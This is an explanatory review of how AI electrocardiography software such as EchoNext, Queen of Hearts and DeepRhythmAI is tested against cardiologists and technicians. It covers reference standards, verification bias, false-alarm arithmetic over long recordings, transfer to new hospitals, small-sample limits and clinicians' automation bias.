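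In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) independently tested EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version of EchoNext, on ECGs from 45,878 patients at another hospital. Its AUC for any structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' test set. For single conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.679 for a thickened left ventricle (left ventricular hypertrophy) to 0.837 for a poorly working right ventricle. Left ventricular hypertrophy was also hard to detect in the CSE study, which suggests that the ECG carries limited information about it.

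### Blocked coronary arteries and angiography

Doctors use the ECG to decide whether a patient with chest pain needs an emergency procedure to open a blocked artery. They mainly look for a raised ST segment, the stretch of tracing between the QRS complex and the T wave. Formal criteria specify how far it must rise and in which leads. A heart attack whose ECG meets them is called a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction). Many patients with a blocked artery have ECGs that do not meet the criteria, and they may wait hours for treatment.

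Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion*, trained a network to find suddenly blocked coronary arteries. The reference standard was mainly angiography, an X-ray test with dye. The test set covered 2,263 hospital visits, and 489 of those patients had an artery that was blocked or needed urgent reopening.

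| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 80.6% | 93.7% | 95 | 111 |
| Two ECG experts | 73.0% | 95.7% | 132 | 77 |
| STEMI criteria | 32.5% | 97.7% | 330 | 41 |

At a stricter threshold with about the same specificity as the STEMI criteria, the network found 65.8% of the cases, twice as many as the criteria did. Its advantage therefore does not come only from raising more alarms.

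The network missed 37 fewer cases than the experts and raised 34 more false alarms, so the total number of errors was almost the same. Herman and colleagues call the two "similar". The experts were two emergency physicians known for their work on these ECG patterns, so an ordinary emergency doctor might well have done worse. They had also co-written the study and helped label the training data. If the network had learned their mistakes, however, those would still have counted as errors, because its answers were checked against angiography.

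An updated version of the software did better than cardiologists in a small Swiss study. Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, used 33 ECGs that emergency doctors in Lausanne had sent to a cardiologist because they were unsure how to read them. Thirteen of the patients had a blocked or nearly blocked artery. The software found all 13 and raised eight false alarms. Three interventional cardiologists missed five, two and five of the blockages and raised six, ten and nine false alarms, respectively. The set included only ECGs that doctors were unsure about, which probably favoured the software. With only 13 blockages, the software's true sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

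The software, Queen of Hearts, received US marketing authorization in September 2026, according to its maker (Powerful Medical, 2026). Other groups are building similar tools. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization of occlusion myocardial* describes one that uses 540,372 emergency ECGs paired with catheterization results.

### Atrial flutter, mapped from inside the heart

Doctors can check a few rhythm diagnoses with electrodes inside the heart. In typical atrial flutter, an electrical signal circles the right atrium through a narrow strip of tissue called the cavotricuspid isthmus. Ablating the isthmus, which means destroying a line of tissue across it, usually cures the flutter. Other fast atrial rhythms can look much the same on an ECG but need a different and often riskier procedure, so doctors want to know beforehand which rhythm the patient has.

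Sau and colleagues took their labels from such procedures. The clinical team had identified the circuit by mapping the atrium, by pacing the heart and observing the response, or by seeing the rhythm stop during ablation. The researchers trained the network on 231 patients and tested it on 57 others. The network was right for 86% of the test patients, compared with a median of 79% for nine electrophysiologists, whose scores ranged from 70% to 84%. The electrophysiologists' consensus was right for 81%, and the difference from the network was not statistically significant.

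The published counts also show what would have happened if that consensus had been the reference standard.

| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 38 | 11 |
| Network wrong | 8 | 0 |

The network agreed with the consensus on 38 of the 57 ECGs. If it had been scored against the consensus, its accuracy would have been 67%, 19 points lower than against the invasive diagnosis. The 11 cases that the network got right and the consensus got wrong would have counted as the network's errors, and the researchers would probably have concluded that it was much worse than the electrophysiologists.

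In this test, the network and the consensus never made the same mistake. The network more often took other rhythms for typical flutter, while the electrophysiologists more often missed it. This is encouraging for using the two together, but 57 patients are too few to show that they rarely make the same mistake. Even if their errors were completely independent, a set of this size would show no shared mistakes about one time in six.

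Sau and colleagues excluded patients whose procedure had not given a clear diagnosis, and everyone in the study had been ill enough to undergo one. The network also can only distinguish typical flutter from the other organized atrial rhythms, so someone has to rule out AF and normal rhythm first.

### Implanted devices and the rhythms without an outside standard

An invasive study lasts a few hours at most, so it cannot check a two-week patch recording, but some implanted devices can. A pacemaker or defibrillator with a wire in the right atrium detects the atria's electrical activity directly. If its wearer also wears a patch, researchers can check whether the atria were fibrillating when the patch software reported AF. The device's signals can also help distinguish VT from a fast atrial rhythm, because when the ventricles beat faster than the atria, the rhythm usually starts in the ventricles.

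This works only if the device stored the signal at that moment and its clock matches the patch's. Someone also has to check the stored signal, because an atrial wire can pick up activity from the ventricles and the device may count it as extra atrial beats. People with these devices already have heart disease, and pacing changes the shape of their ECG, so their results may not apply to other patch users.

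The small monitors that doctors insert under the skin of the chest are less independent of the ECG, because they have no wire in the heart and record an ECG themselves. Such a monitor can show that a patient had AF on a day when nobody took an ordinary ECG, but when a tracing is disputed, it mainly provides another ECG.

Most rhythm labels cannot be checked against evidence other than the ECG. Corabian and Kors both divide ECG diagnoses into three types. Type A covers heart conditions that other evidence can confirm, such as hypertrophy and infarction. Type B covers rhythm and conduction disorders, for which the criteria come from the ECG itself. Type C covers descriptions of the tracing, such as unusual T waves. A type B label such as first-degree AV block depends on the PR interval, and an ultrasound scan cannot show that a careful measurement of that interval is wrong.

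Electrodes in the heart can settle even some type B questions, as they did in the flutter study, but few patients have them while wearing a patch. For other patients, researchers have to rely on readers or on a better ECG, such as a 12-lead recording made at the same time as the single-lead one.

### Patients who never have the confirming test

Doctors order scans and angiograms for the patients who seem most likely to be ill. If researchers then study only patients with a confirmed result, they can distort the software's scores considerably, a problem called verification bias.

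In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a diseased valve. The software flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors see the flags and scan 80% of the flagged patients but only 10% of the others.

| | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, not flagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| Scanned patients | 64 | 2 | 72 | 81 |

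The software's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity 90%. Among the scanned patients, sensitivity appears to be 64/66, or 97%, and specificity 81/153, or 53%. Researchers who know the scanning rates can correct this by dividing each count by the scanning rate for that group, so that 64/0.8 gives 80 and 2/0.1 gives 20. The correction fails if doctors also consider symptoms or a heart murmur when they choose whom to scan, which they nearly always do.

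EchoNext's developers met this problem when they ran the network for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. Doctors did not see the results. The network rated more than 7,500 patients as high-risk, and 55% of them later had an echocardiogram for other reasons. Nearly three-quarters of those scans found structural heart disease. The other 45% of high-risk patients were not scanned, so the network's positive predictive value could be anywhere from about 41%, if none of them had the disease, to about 86%, if all of them did. It was probably below three-quarters, because doctors had presumably scanned the patients who seemed more ill. The hospital estimates that scanning the rest would have found about 2,000 more patients with disease, but this assumes that the unscanned patients had disease as often as the scanned ones.

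In heart attack studies, the choice of patients can make the software look better. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026) tested Queen of Hearts on 2,523 patients whom doctors at three US centres had sent for emergency angiography. The software flagged 93.8% of the 2,076 patients whose heart attack came from a blocked or narrowed artery. But the registry did not include patients whose blockage the doctors had overlooked, and those patients need the software most.

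Sharkey and colleagues report a specificity of 79.7%, based on 133 patients who had neither a heart attack nor a responsible artery. They left out 314 patients who had heart muscle damage but no responsible artery, because the software was not trained to tell these conditions apart and no known ECG criteria do so reliably. The software flagged 193 of these patients, so counting all 314 as patients without a blockage would lower the specificity to 51%.

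The Swedish study *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* avoided much of this selection by starting with 24,511 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain. The researchers searched registers, health records and angiograms for blocked arteries and found 467. Their own network detected 62% of these cases, compared with 27% for the STEMI criteria at the same specificity. The 62% cannot be compared directly with the US figure because the software was different and the Swedish cases were harder, since ambulances had taken patients with an obvious STEMI straight to treatment.

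### Errors, cut-offs and delays in the confirming test

Even when every patient has the confirming test, someone has to turn its result into a yes or no. In EchoNext-Mini, a left ventricular wall of 1.3 centimetres is labelled as thickened and one of 1.2 as normal. A US-cleared program for pulmonary hypertension looks for signs of a mean pressure above 20 mmHg in the lung arteries (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). A patient at 21 counts as positive and one at 20 as negative, although their hearts may hardly differ.

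The definition of a positive case can change the results a lot. Herman and colleagues counted an artery as positive if little or no blood was flowing through it, or if blood was flowing but doctors had reopened it urgently. With this definition, 78% of the network's alarms were correct. When they counted only arteries with little or no flow, 49% of the same alarms were correct.

The broader definition also brings the ECG back into the reference standard. Doctors use the ECG to help decide how urgently to treat, so a patient with an alarming tracing is more likely to count as positive. Only 62% of the patients had an angiogram. Others counted as negative because repeated blood tests showed no change in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. That is a sensible way to rule out a heart attack, but it means different patients had different reference tests.

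Missing data can introduce errors too. The EchoNext labels treat a blank field in the scan report as "no disease". Otabor and colleagues found that only 11.5% of their reports had a grade for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve. When they filled the gaps using valve measurements, they found 278 patients with the disease whom the blank-field rule would have labelled negative. These patients made up under 1% of those the rule would have labelled negative, but about 12% of all patients with aortic stenosis.

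The heart can also change between the two tests. EchoNext labels an ECG positive if a scan within the following year shows the condition (*Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening*, 2026). Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, point out that a scan many months later may show disease that developed after the ECG, or miss disease that treatment has improved. In Otabor and colleagues' data, half the patients had their scan within two days, and limiting the gap to 30 days barely changed the AUC. But so few patients had long gaps that the overall AUC is weak evidence of how well the software works for them.

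Zimmerli and colleagues note that a blocked artery can reopen before the angiogram, sometimes because of the drugs given on arrival. Patients in Herman and colleagues' study who had an angiogram waited a median of 13.4 hours for it. The ECG may therefore have shown a real blockage that the angiogram did not, and a correct reading of that ECG would be counted as a false alarm.

Errors in diagnoses made without the ECG usually distort the comparison less than a cardiologist panel's errors do. A badly angled ultrasound probe, for example, is unrelated to how a cardiologist reads a P wave, so such errors mostly narrow the gap between the software's score and the cardiologists' without reversing it. The exceptions are standards that depend partly on the ECG, such as whether the patient was treated urgently.

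### Beating cardiologists at a task they do not normally do

Pierre Elias, who led the EchoNext work, was taught in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal structural heart disease. He told Physics World that he had read more than 10,000 ECGs and still could not see what the network detects. Cardiologists who suspect a faulty valve normally listen to the heart and order a scan, but in the comparison with EchoNext they had to predict the scan's result from an ECG tracing.

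EchoNext's lead over cardiologists is good evidence that ECGs contain information about structural heart disease that cardiologists do not use. It shows that EchoNext is better at detecting the disease from an ECG, but not that it is better at diagnosing it, because cardiologists would make that diagnosis with ultrasound. Describing both this and the Stanford result as "outperforming cardiologists" hides the difference. The Stanford comparison is more relevant to practice because reading rhythms is part of a cardiologist's normal work, but its reference labels are weaker.

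Heart attacks and atrial flutter come closest to combining a task familiar to specialists with a standard largely independent of the ECG. The software's results are more modest there, and only the small Lausanne study showed it to be clearly more accurate overall than the specialists.

It would be more useful to compare EchoNext with the way doctors now decide whom to scan. The eight-month run offers a partial comparison, since scans of patients the network had rated high-risk found disease about twice as often as first scans in general. However, doctors had also chosen these patients for scans, without knowing the network's rating. To test the network's choices alone, researchers could have the network and the doctors each allocate the same number of scans among the same patients, then count how many people with disease each approach finds.

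## From selected test recordings to monitored patients

Even if the reference labels are correct and the software reads the test recordings better than cardiologists do, a hospital can rely on the result only if those recordings represent the patients it will monitor and the score weights errors by the harm they cause.

### False alarms over a two-week recording

Hannun and colleagues enriched the Stanford test set because a few hundred excerpts chosen at random would have contained almost no VT. As a result, the set lacks the hours of unremarkable heartbeats that make up most of a patch recording, and even a low error rate over those hours can produce many false alarms.

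The researchers matched the network's specificity for VT to the cardiologists' average of 0.996, so the network wrongly flagged 0.4% of the 1.28-second intervals without VT. A 14-day recording has about 945,000 such intervals. If the specificity carried over, a patient without VT would get some 3,800 false flags (945,000 × 0.004). If the patient instead had one eight-second run of VT, it would fill about six intervals. With a sensitivity of 70.2%, the network would flag about four of them, and someone would have to find those four among some 3,800 false ones.

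This estimate is crude. The test set contained many rhythms that resemble VT, so the network's specificity on ordinary heartbeats is probably higher. False flags also come in clusters, so a minute of misread AF produces 47 flags that a reader can dismiss at a glance. However, two weeks of wearing a patch include exercise, showers and loose electrodes, and 328 short excerpts can contain few examples of these. The cardiologists' average specificity was also 0.996, so a cardiologist who judged each interval in isolation would raise as many false flags. Hannun and colleagues suggest that cardiologists avoid this in practice by using the surrounding recording and their knowledge of how common each arrhythmia is.

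The same arithmetic applies to AF. *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) reports a specificity of 0.72 to 0.98 for AF detection with the usual 30-second windows. Over 14 days, that would mean about 800 to 11,300 windows wrongly flagged as AF in someone without it. The paper's new network analyses up to 20 minutes of consecutive windows together, and its performance fell less on recordings from other institutions.

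### DeepRhythmAI on complete recordings

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues avoided much of this extrapolation in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Nature Medicine, 2025). They tested DeepRhythmAI, a set of neural networks from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics, on complete recordings from 14,606 patients to see what would happen if the software replaced the technicians who normally analyse such recordings and sent its findings directly to doctors.

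The patients were a random sample of people US doctors had referred for monitoring between 2016 and 2019. They wore a two-lead device for an average of 14 days each, or 211,010 days in total. A group of 167 certified technicians had already analysed the recordings as part of their normal work, with the help of an older program. The researchers then ran DeepRhythmAI on the same signals, none of which were in its training data.

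Because no panel could label 211,010 days by hand, a script searched recordings in random order for events that the software, the technicians or both had marked, and cut out a 34-second strip for each. It took at most one strip per patient for each rhythm and each method. It stopped at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when it ran out of recordings. This produced 5,235 usable strips, 2,236 of them for critical arrhythmias.

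Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled every beat, first separately and then by consensus. They did not know why the script had selected a strip. They saw markers where DeepRhythmAI had detected each heartbeat, but the markers did not show the type of beat.

The critical arrhythmias were AF or supraventricular tachycardia lasting at least 30 seconds, VT at 120 beats a minute or more for at least ten seconds, asystole (no heartbeat) for at least 3.5 seconds, and any third-degree AV block. A diagnosis counted as missed only if the software or the technician found none of the patient's episodes in the recording. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in a blog post with the same title as the paper, arguing that a patient with seven episodes still gets the right diagnosis and treatment if the report lists five.

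DeepRhythmAI's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. It missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3, about 14 times as many. The technicians' disadvantage grew with the length of the recording, from a factor of 7.8 for one or two days to 17.9 for eight days or more. (The paper also says "17 times fewer" missed diagnoses. That figure comes from a secondary analysis, in which reporting one critical arrhythmia as another did not count as a miss.)

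The software raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5. That is roughly one for every six 14-day recordings, compared with one for every 14. The software's false alarms were still far fewer than the thousands of flags calculated above, partly because the researchers counted whole episodes of a minimum length rather than single intervals.

### Similar F1 scores, opposite errors

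The software and the technicians performed about equally well by overall F1 score alone, at 82.7% and 81.5% respectively. The rates below are per 1,000 patients.

| Critical arrhythmia | Missed: software | Missed: technicians | Wrongly reported: software | Wrongly reported: technicians | F1: software | F1: technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 1.1 | 12.0 | 27 | 14 | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 1.6 | 20.6 | 24 | 18 | 81.8% | 64.3% |
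| Asystole | 0 | 5.6 | 15 | 2 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| VT | 0.1 | 2.5 | 18 | 2 | 42.6% | 66.0% |
| Third-degree AV block | 0.3 | 3.8 | 7 | 1 | 66.9% | 62.2% |

Across all rows, the software missed about 41 fewer diagnoses per 1,000 patients than the technicians did and wrongly reported about 53 more. It is therefore the better choice if a missed diagnosis does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong report. For VT alone, a miss would have to be between six and seven times as harmful, because the software wrongly reported about 16 more cases and missed 2.4 fewer. Only 27.2% of its VT reports were correct, compared with 67.7% of the technicians'. Choosing by F1 would favor the technicians for VT, although they missed more than a third of the patients who had it.

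Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues consider false alarms generally harmless because the cardiologist who receives the report can correct them. The study did not test this, since no doctor treated a patient based on the software's reports.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that analysis by DeepRhythmAI alone is safe. They point out that it exceeded a negative predictive value of 99% and a positive predictive value of 70%, the benchmarks for a blood test that doctors use to rule out heart attacks. This is weak support, and the counts of missed diagnoses are much better evidence. The technicians passed both benchmarks too, with 99.1% and 82.7%. A high negative predictive value is also easy to reach for a rare condition. About seven in 1,000 of these patients had VT, so a program that never reported VT would have a negative predictive value of 99.3% for it. And the software's positive predictive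 value was below 70% for each of VT, third-degree block and asystole.

The study also classifies all second-degree AV block as noncritical, without separating the dangerous Mobitz type II from the mostly harmless type I.

### Diagnoses that both readers missed

The panels received a strip as a possible arrhythmia only if the software or a technician had marked it as one. If both overlooked all of a patient's VT, the study counted that patient as free of VT. The panels also read some strips marked as normal rhythm or noise, but all 5,235 strips cover only about two of the 211,010 days.

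If the software and the technicians miss diagnoses independently of each other, we can estimate how many both missed. The software missed 1.7% of the diagnoses that the technicians found. If it also missed 1.7% of those they did not find, fewer than one diagnosis per 1,000 patients would have been missed by both. But a brief episode in a noisy stretch of the recording is hard for both to detect, so the true number is probably higher.

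Suppose the software and the technicians shared ten uncounted misses per 1,000. The software's misses would rise from 3.2 to 13.2 and the technicians' from 44.3 to 54.3. Johnson and colleagues are right that the software would still miss fewer, and the difference would stay at 41. But the ratio of the technicians' misses to the software's would fall from 14 to about four, and the software's sensitivity would fall from 98.6% to about 94.5%. Researchers could measure shared misses by having experts read a random sample of recordings in full.

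The study also does not compare the software with cardiologists. Despite its broad title, Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings* states that the researchers did not set out to show that AI matches or beats cardiologists. The study compared the software with technicians who used an older program, and some of their misses probably originated in that program. A technician using DeepRhythmAI might have kept its low miss rate and rejected many of its false alarms, but nobody tested that combination.

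Medicalgorithmics provided the technology, data curation and statistical analyses. It also paid the lead researcher consulting fees, although she had designed the study before receiving them and the steering committee included no company employees.

### Scores that weigh errors by harm

The organisers of the PhysioNet Challenge tried to make the score reflect the harm a wrong diagnosis could do. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, by Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, describes a table of rewards that cardiologists drew up for the 2020 competition. A correct diagnosis earns 1, and a wrong one usually earns between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on how similar the two conditions are in risk and treatment. Reporting atrial fibrillation as atrial flutter earns 0.5, while reporting it as a normal rhythm earns 0.2.

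The organisers divide each reward by the number of distinct labels in the reference and the program's output combined. Both examples have two, so the recordings contribute 0.25 and 0.1. The organisers then rescale the total so that a perfect program scores 1 and a program that labels every recording normal scores 0.

The rewards are symmetric, so reporting AF in someone with a normal rhythm earns the same 0.2 as missing AF in someone who has it. The score therefore reflects which conditions are dangerous to confuse, but not whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. It also leaves out VT and complete AV block, which are among the most dangerous rhythms. The organisers chose the 27 scored diagnoses partly because they were relatively common. Perez Alday and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal rewards would differ between institutions.

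Decision curve analysis, by contrast, explicitly sets how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one patient. A doctor who would order a scan for any patient with at least a 10% chance of disease accepts up to nine unnecessary scans for each patient found. The net benefit at that threshold is the number of patients found minus one-ninth of the number of false alarms.

Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, applied this method to a network designed to detect a weak left ventricle, with ultrasound as the reference standard. Of every 1,000 patients at the test sites, about 87 had the condition. The network identified 71 of them and wrongly flagged 173 patients who did not have it.

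| Policy, per 1,000 patients | Patients found | Unnecessary scans | Net benefit at nine scans per patient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan those the network flags | 71 | 173 | 52 |
| Scan everyone | 87 | 913 | −14 |

Which policy is best depends on how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to find one more patient. If more than about 45 are acceptable, scanning everyone would be better than following the network at this setting. Ozek and colleagues report that the network did better than both simple policies at thresholds from 5% to 16%, which correspond to accepting about 19 and five unnecessary scans per patient found.

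This kind of analysis needs realistic probabilities, and enriched training data can distort them. Ozek and colleagues gave extra weight to patients with the condition during training. The network then estimated an average risk of 28.4% at the test sites, although only 8.7% of the patients had the condition. A simple correction, fitted on other patients, lowered the average to 8.6% without changing who was flagged.

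### New hospitals and new devices

Researchers often estimate a model's performance by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on one part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) cites several studies in which this method overestimated how well a model would perform on data from a new source.

The 2020 PhysioNet Challenge tested programs on hidden recordings from three sources. The average score fell by 47% between a Chinese test set and one from the US state of Georgia, and by another 57% on recordings from an undisclosed American institution that had supplied no training data. Perez Alday and colleagues suspect that most teams had fitted their programs too closely to the Chinese data. The Chinese test set was also easier because it had fewer diagnoses, in more equal numbers. Some programs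 failed to run on the undisclosed institution's recordings because its machines took a different number of measurements per second.

The organisers provided about twice as many training recordings in 2021. In *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, Reyna, Sadr and colleagues report how the scores of 39 entries changed between the validation data and each hidden test set. With all 12 leads, scores fell by a median of 3% in the Georgia set, 10% in the Chinese set, 14% at the University of Michigan (which had supplied no training data) and 39% at the undisclosed institution.

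These drops come from differences in labelling as well as from misread ECGs. Some of the labels came from machines, some from a single cardiologist and some from several, and Reyna and colleagues note that experts may have applied different criteria. A program that has learned one hospital's labelling habits scores lower at another hospital even where its reading is defensible. To separate the two causes, cardiologists would have to relabel a sample of ECGs from each hospital under the same rules.

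Using two leads instead of 12 affected the 2021 scores much less than changing hospitals did, but the teams had prepared their programs for the smaller sets of leads. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports that removing all but one or two leads, to simulate simpler devices, lowered the average AUCs of several existing 12-lead models by between 12 and 35 points on a 100-point scale. A model with an AUC of 0.90 would fall to between 0.78 and 0.55, and 0.55 is little better than guessing. These were still hospital recordings, so the figures do not include the extra noise of a wearable device.

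Recent results on arrhythmias vary from one database to another. In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), a model trained on the MIT-BIH database reached an F1 of 0.93 on one outside database but only 0.55 on two others. When the researchers trained it on VitalDB, which contains recordings from surgical patients, its F1 on one outside database was 0.09.

AF detection can transfer better to new data. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.93 for two models on three outside databases. But on one of these databases, where the models had similar AUCs of 0.93 and 0.95, one classified 22.9% of the recording windows as AF and the other classified 34.1%. A model that still ranks patients well at a new site may therefore need a new threshold there.

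Moving ECG software from selected test recordings to monitored patients can increase false alarms. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly available network on 592 ten-second segments from bedside monitors in an Amsterdam intensive care unit. The network detected 96.5% of the segments with atrial fibrillation (AF), but only 35.9% of its AF reports were correct, and its F1 score was 0.52. It raised about 200 false alarms on the 475 segments without AF, which a hospital that checked only sensitivity would have missed.

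The researchers then retrained the network on two public datasets selected for consistent labels, and its F1 for AF rose to 0.81. Adding local recordings, with labels taken from the nurses' hourly notes, raised it to 0.83. The improvement is large, but the retrained network is in effect a different product from the one they first tested, and the evidence for it comes from a single hospital.

Ozek and colleagues found almost no drop in their network's AUC, from 0.880 at the hospitals that had supplied training data to 0.878 at three that had not. But all three belonged to health systems whose other sites had supplied training data, so they may have shared equipment and working practices with those sites. Even so, the AUC ranged from 0.836 at one of the three to 0.917 at another.

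### Differences between groups of patients

Software can work poorly for one group of patients even when its average performance across all patients is good. Ozek and colleagues' network had a specificity of 89.3% in patients under 60 and 72.3% in those over 75. Given how common the condition was in each group, about 40% of the network's alarms were correct in the younger patients but only 24% in the older ones. Specificity was 70.2% in patients with AF and 57.0% in those with heart muscle disease.

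Age had a similar effect on a single-lead wearable. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) reports that a model worked about equally well for men and women at an outside hospital, but less well with increasing age for most conditions. The paper suggests that conduction delays and AF, which become more common with age, obscure subtler signs of structural disease. Older people are also more likely to have heart disease, so a test set with too many young patients would overstate how well the software works.

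In Ozek and colleagues' test as a whole, 29.1% of the alarms were correct. All the patients had undergone an ultrasound scan, and 8.7% had a weak ventricle. Ozek and colleagues put the prevalence in the general population at 3–6%, and at that rate only about 12–21% of the alarms would be correct.

### Recordings that nobody can read

Some recordings are too noisy to interpret, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 people with AF each make a recording, 15 of the recordings are unreadable, and the software finds AF in 80 of the other 85. If the researchers exclude the unreadable recordings, sensitivity is 94%. If they count those recordings as missed cases, it is 80%. The first figure describes how the software performs on readable recordings, and the second is closer to what a patient can expect from one attempt. If the software tells patients that a recording has failed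 and they can repeat it, sensitivity will be somewhere between the two figures.

Galanty and colleagues excluded only eight of their 600 segments as unreadable. Their retrained networks did worse on noisy segments that the physicians could still interpret than on clean ones, though few segments were noisy.

Hannun and colleagues instead made noise one of their 12 labels, so recognising an unreadable signal counted as a correct answer. At the matched specificity, the network recognised 80.3% of the intervals that the committees had labelled as noise. It gave the rest a rhythm label, although the committees had judged their rhythm unreadable. These errors deserve a separate line in any report of results, because a wrong "normal" on an unreadable signal may mean that no one repeats the test.

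### What a small sample can rule out

Ozek and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for Asian patients, but only seven of the Asian patients in the test had the condition. Sensitivity was also 100% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, only one of whom had the condition. The researchers advise caution with these figures.

If the software misses a share *p* of all cases, the probability that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Software with a true miss rate of 10% would still find all 30 of 30 cases about 4% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate only if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. For 30 cases without a miss, this rules out only miss rates above 9.5%. For larger samples without a miss, the limit is about 3/*n*.

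| Cases tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Stanford network apparently found 16 of 17 VT recordings. By the same standard, its true miss rate could be as high as 25%.

Published confidence intervals can understate this uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues report that DeepRhythmAI's sensitivity for asystole was 100%, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases. If the observed cases include no misses, none of the new samples will either, however few cases there are. With no misses in 200 true cases, for example, a miss rate of 1.5% would still be possible.

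The same limit applies to false alarms. Even if the network had raised no false VT flags on the Stanford test set's 7,544 intervals, the data would have been compatible with a false alarm rate of 0.04%, or nearly 380 false flags in a 14-day recording. The data would actually allow an even higher rate, because intervals from the same patient resemble one another and so are not independent.

To rule out a miss rate above 1% for VT, researchers would need about 300 patients who have it. At the rate of VT in the DeepRhythmAI study, they would have to monitor more than 40,000 unselected people to find that many. Enrichment is therefore hard to avoid when measuring how often software misses a rare rhythm. Measuring false alarms does not require enrichment, because ordinary recordings are plentiful. Developers can use an enriched set to measure misses and complete recordings from unselected patients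 to measure false alarms.

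## What happens when clinicians act on the software's reading

A hospital that relies on the software's standalone score assumes that the software will perform as well when clinicians use it. Johnson and colleagues propose sending DeepRhythmAI's findings to doctors without a technician's review, but a doctor would still decide what to do about them.

### How advice changes a reader's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to give up one's own correct answer for a machine's. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

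In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) tested whether the computer's interpretation can lead clinicians to misread ECGs. They had internal medicine residents read some ECGs with the computer's interpretation and some without it, then scored the residents' findings against cardiologists' labels.

| ECGs | Findings correct without computer advice | Findings correct with computer advice |
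|---|---|---|
| All | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Computer's advice correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Computer's advice incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The eight-point drop with incorrect advice was not statistically significant, but the advice clearly influenced residents on another measure. They agreed with the computer's error 67.7% of the time when they could see it and 34.6% when they could not, so they would have made about half of those errors without seeing it. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) similarly reports that a single incorrect suggestion substantially reduced accuracy in another ECG experiment.

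Whether advice helps depends on how often it corrects readers' mistakes and how often it leads them to give up right answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both in 46 physicians, who answered clinical questions before and after seeing a language model's answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 64% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, but gave up their own answer in 35% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

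As an invented example of what these rates would mean, suppose a reader is right on 75% of ECGs and the software on 90%, with independent errors. The reader is wrong and the software right on 22.5% of recordings, and the reader is right and the software wrong on 7.5%. At the rates above, the reader gains 14.4 percentage points from good advice and loses 2.6 from bad advice, reaching 86.8%, which is better than the reader alone but worse than the software alone. If the software were right only half the time, perhaps because it performed poorly on a new hospital's recordings, the reader would fall to about 70%, five points worse than without the software.

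These rates depend on how the advice is presented. When the language model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The citations made the advice more persuasive without helping physicians tell good advice from bad.

Early experience with a system also seems to matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the suggestions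 wrong unusually often, so the experiment shows how strongly trust can mislead readers but doesn't measure how often it does so at work.

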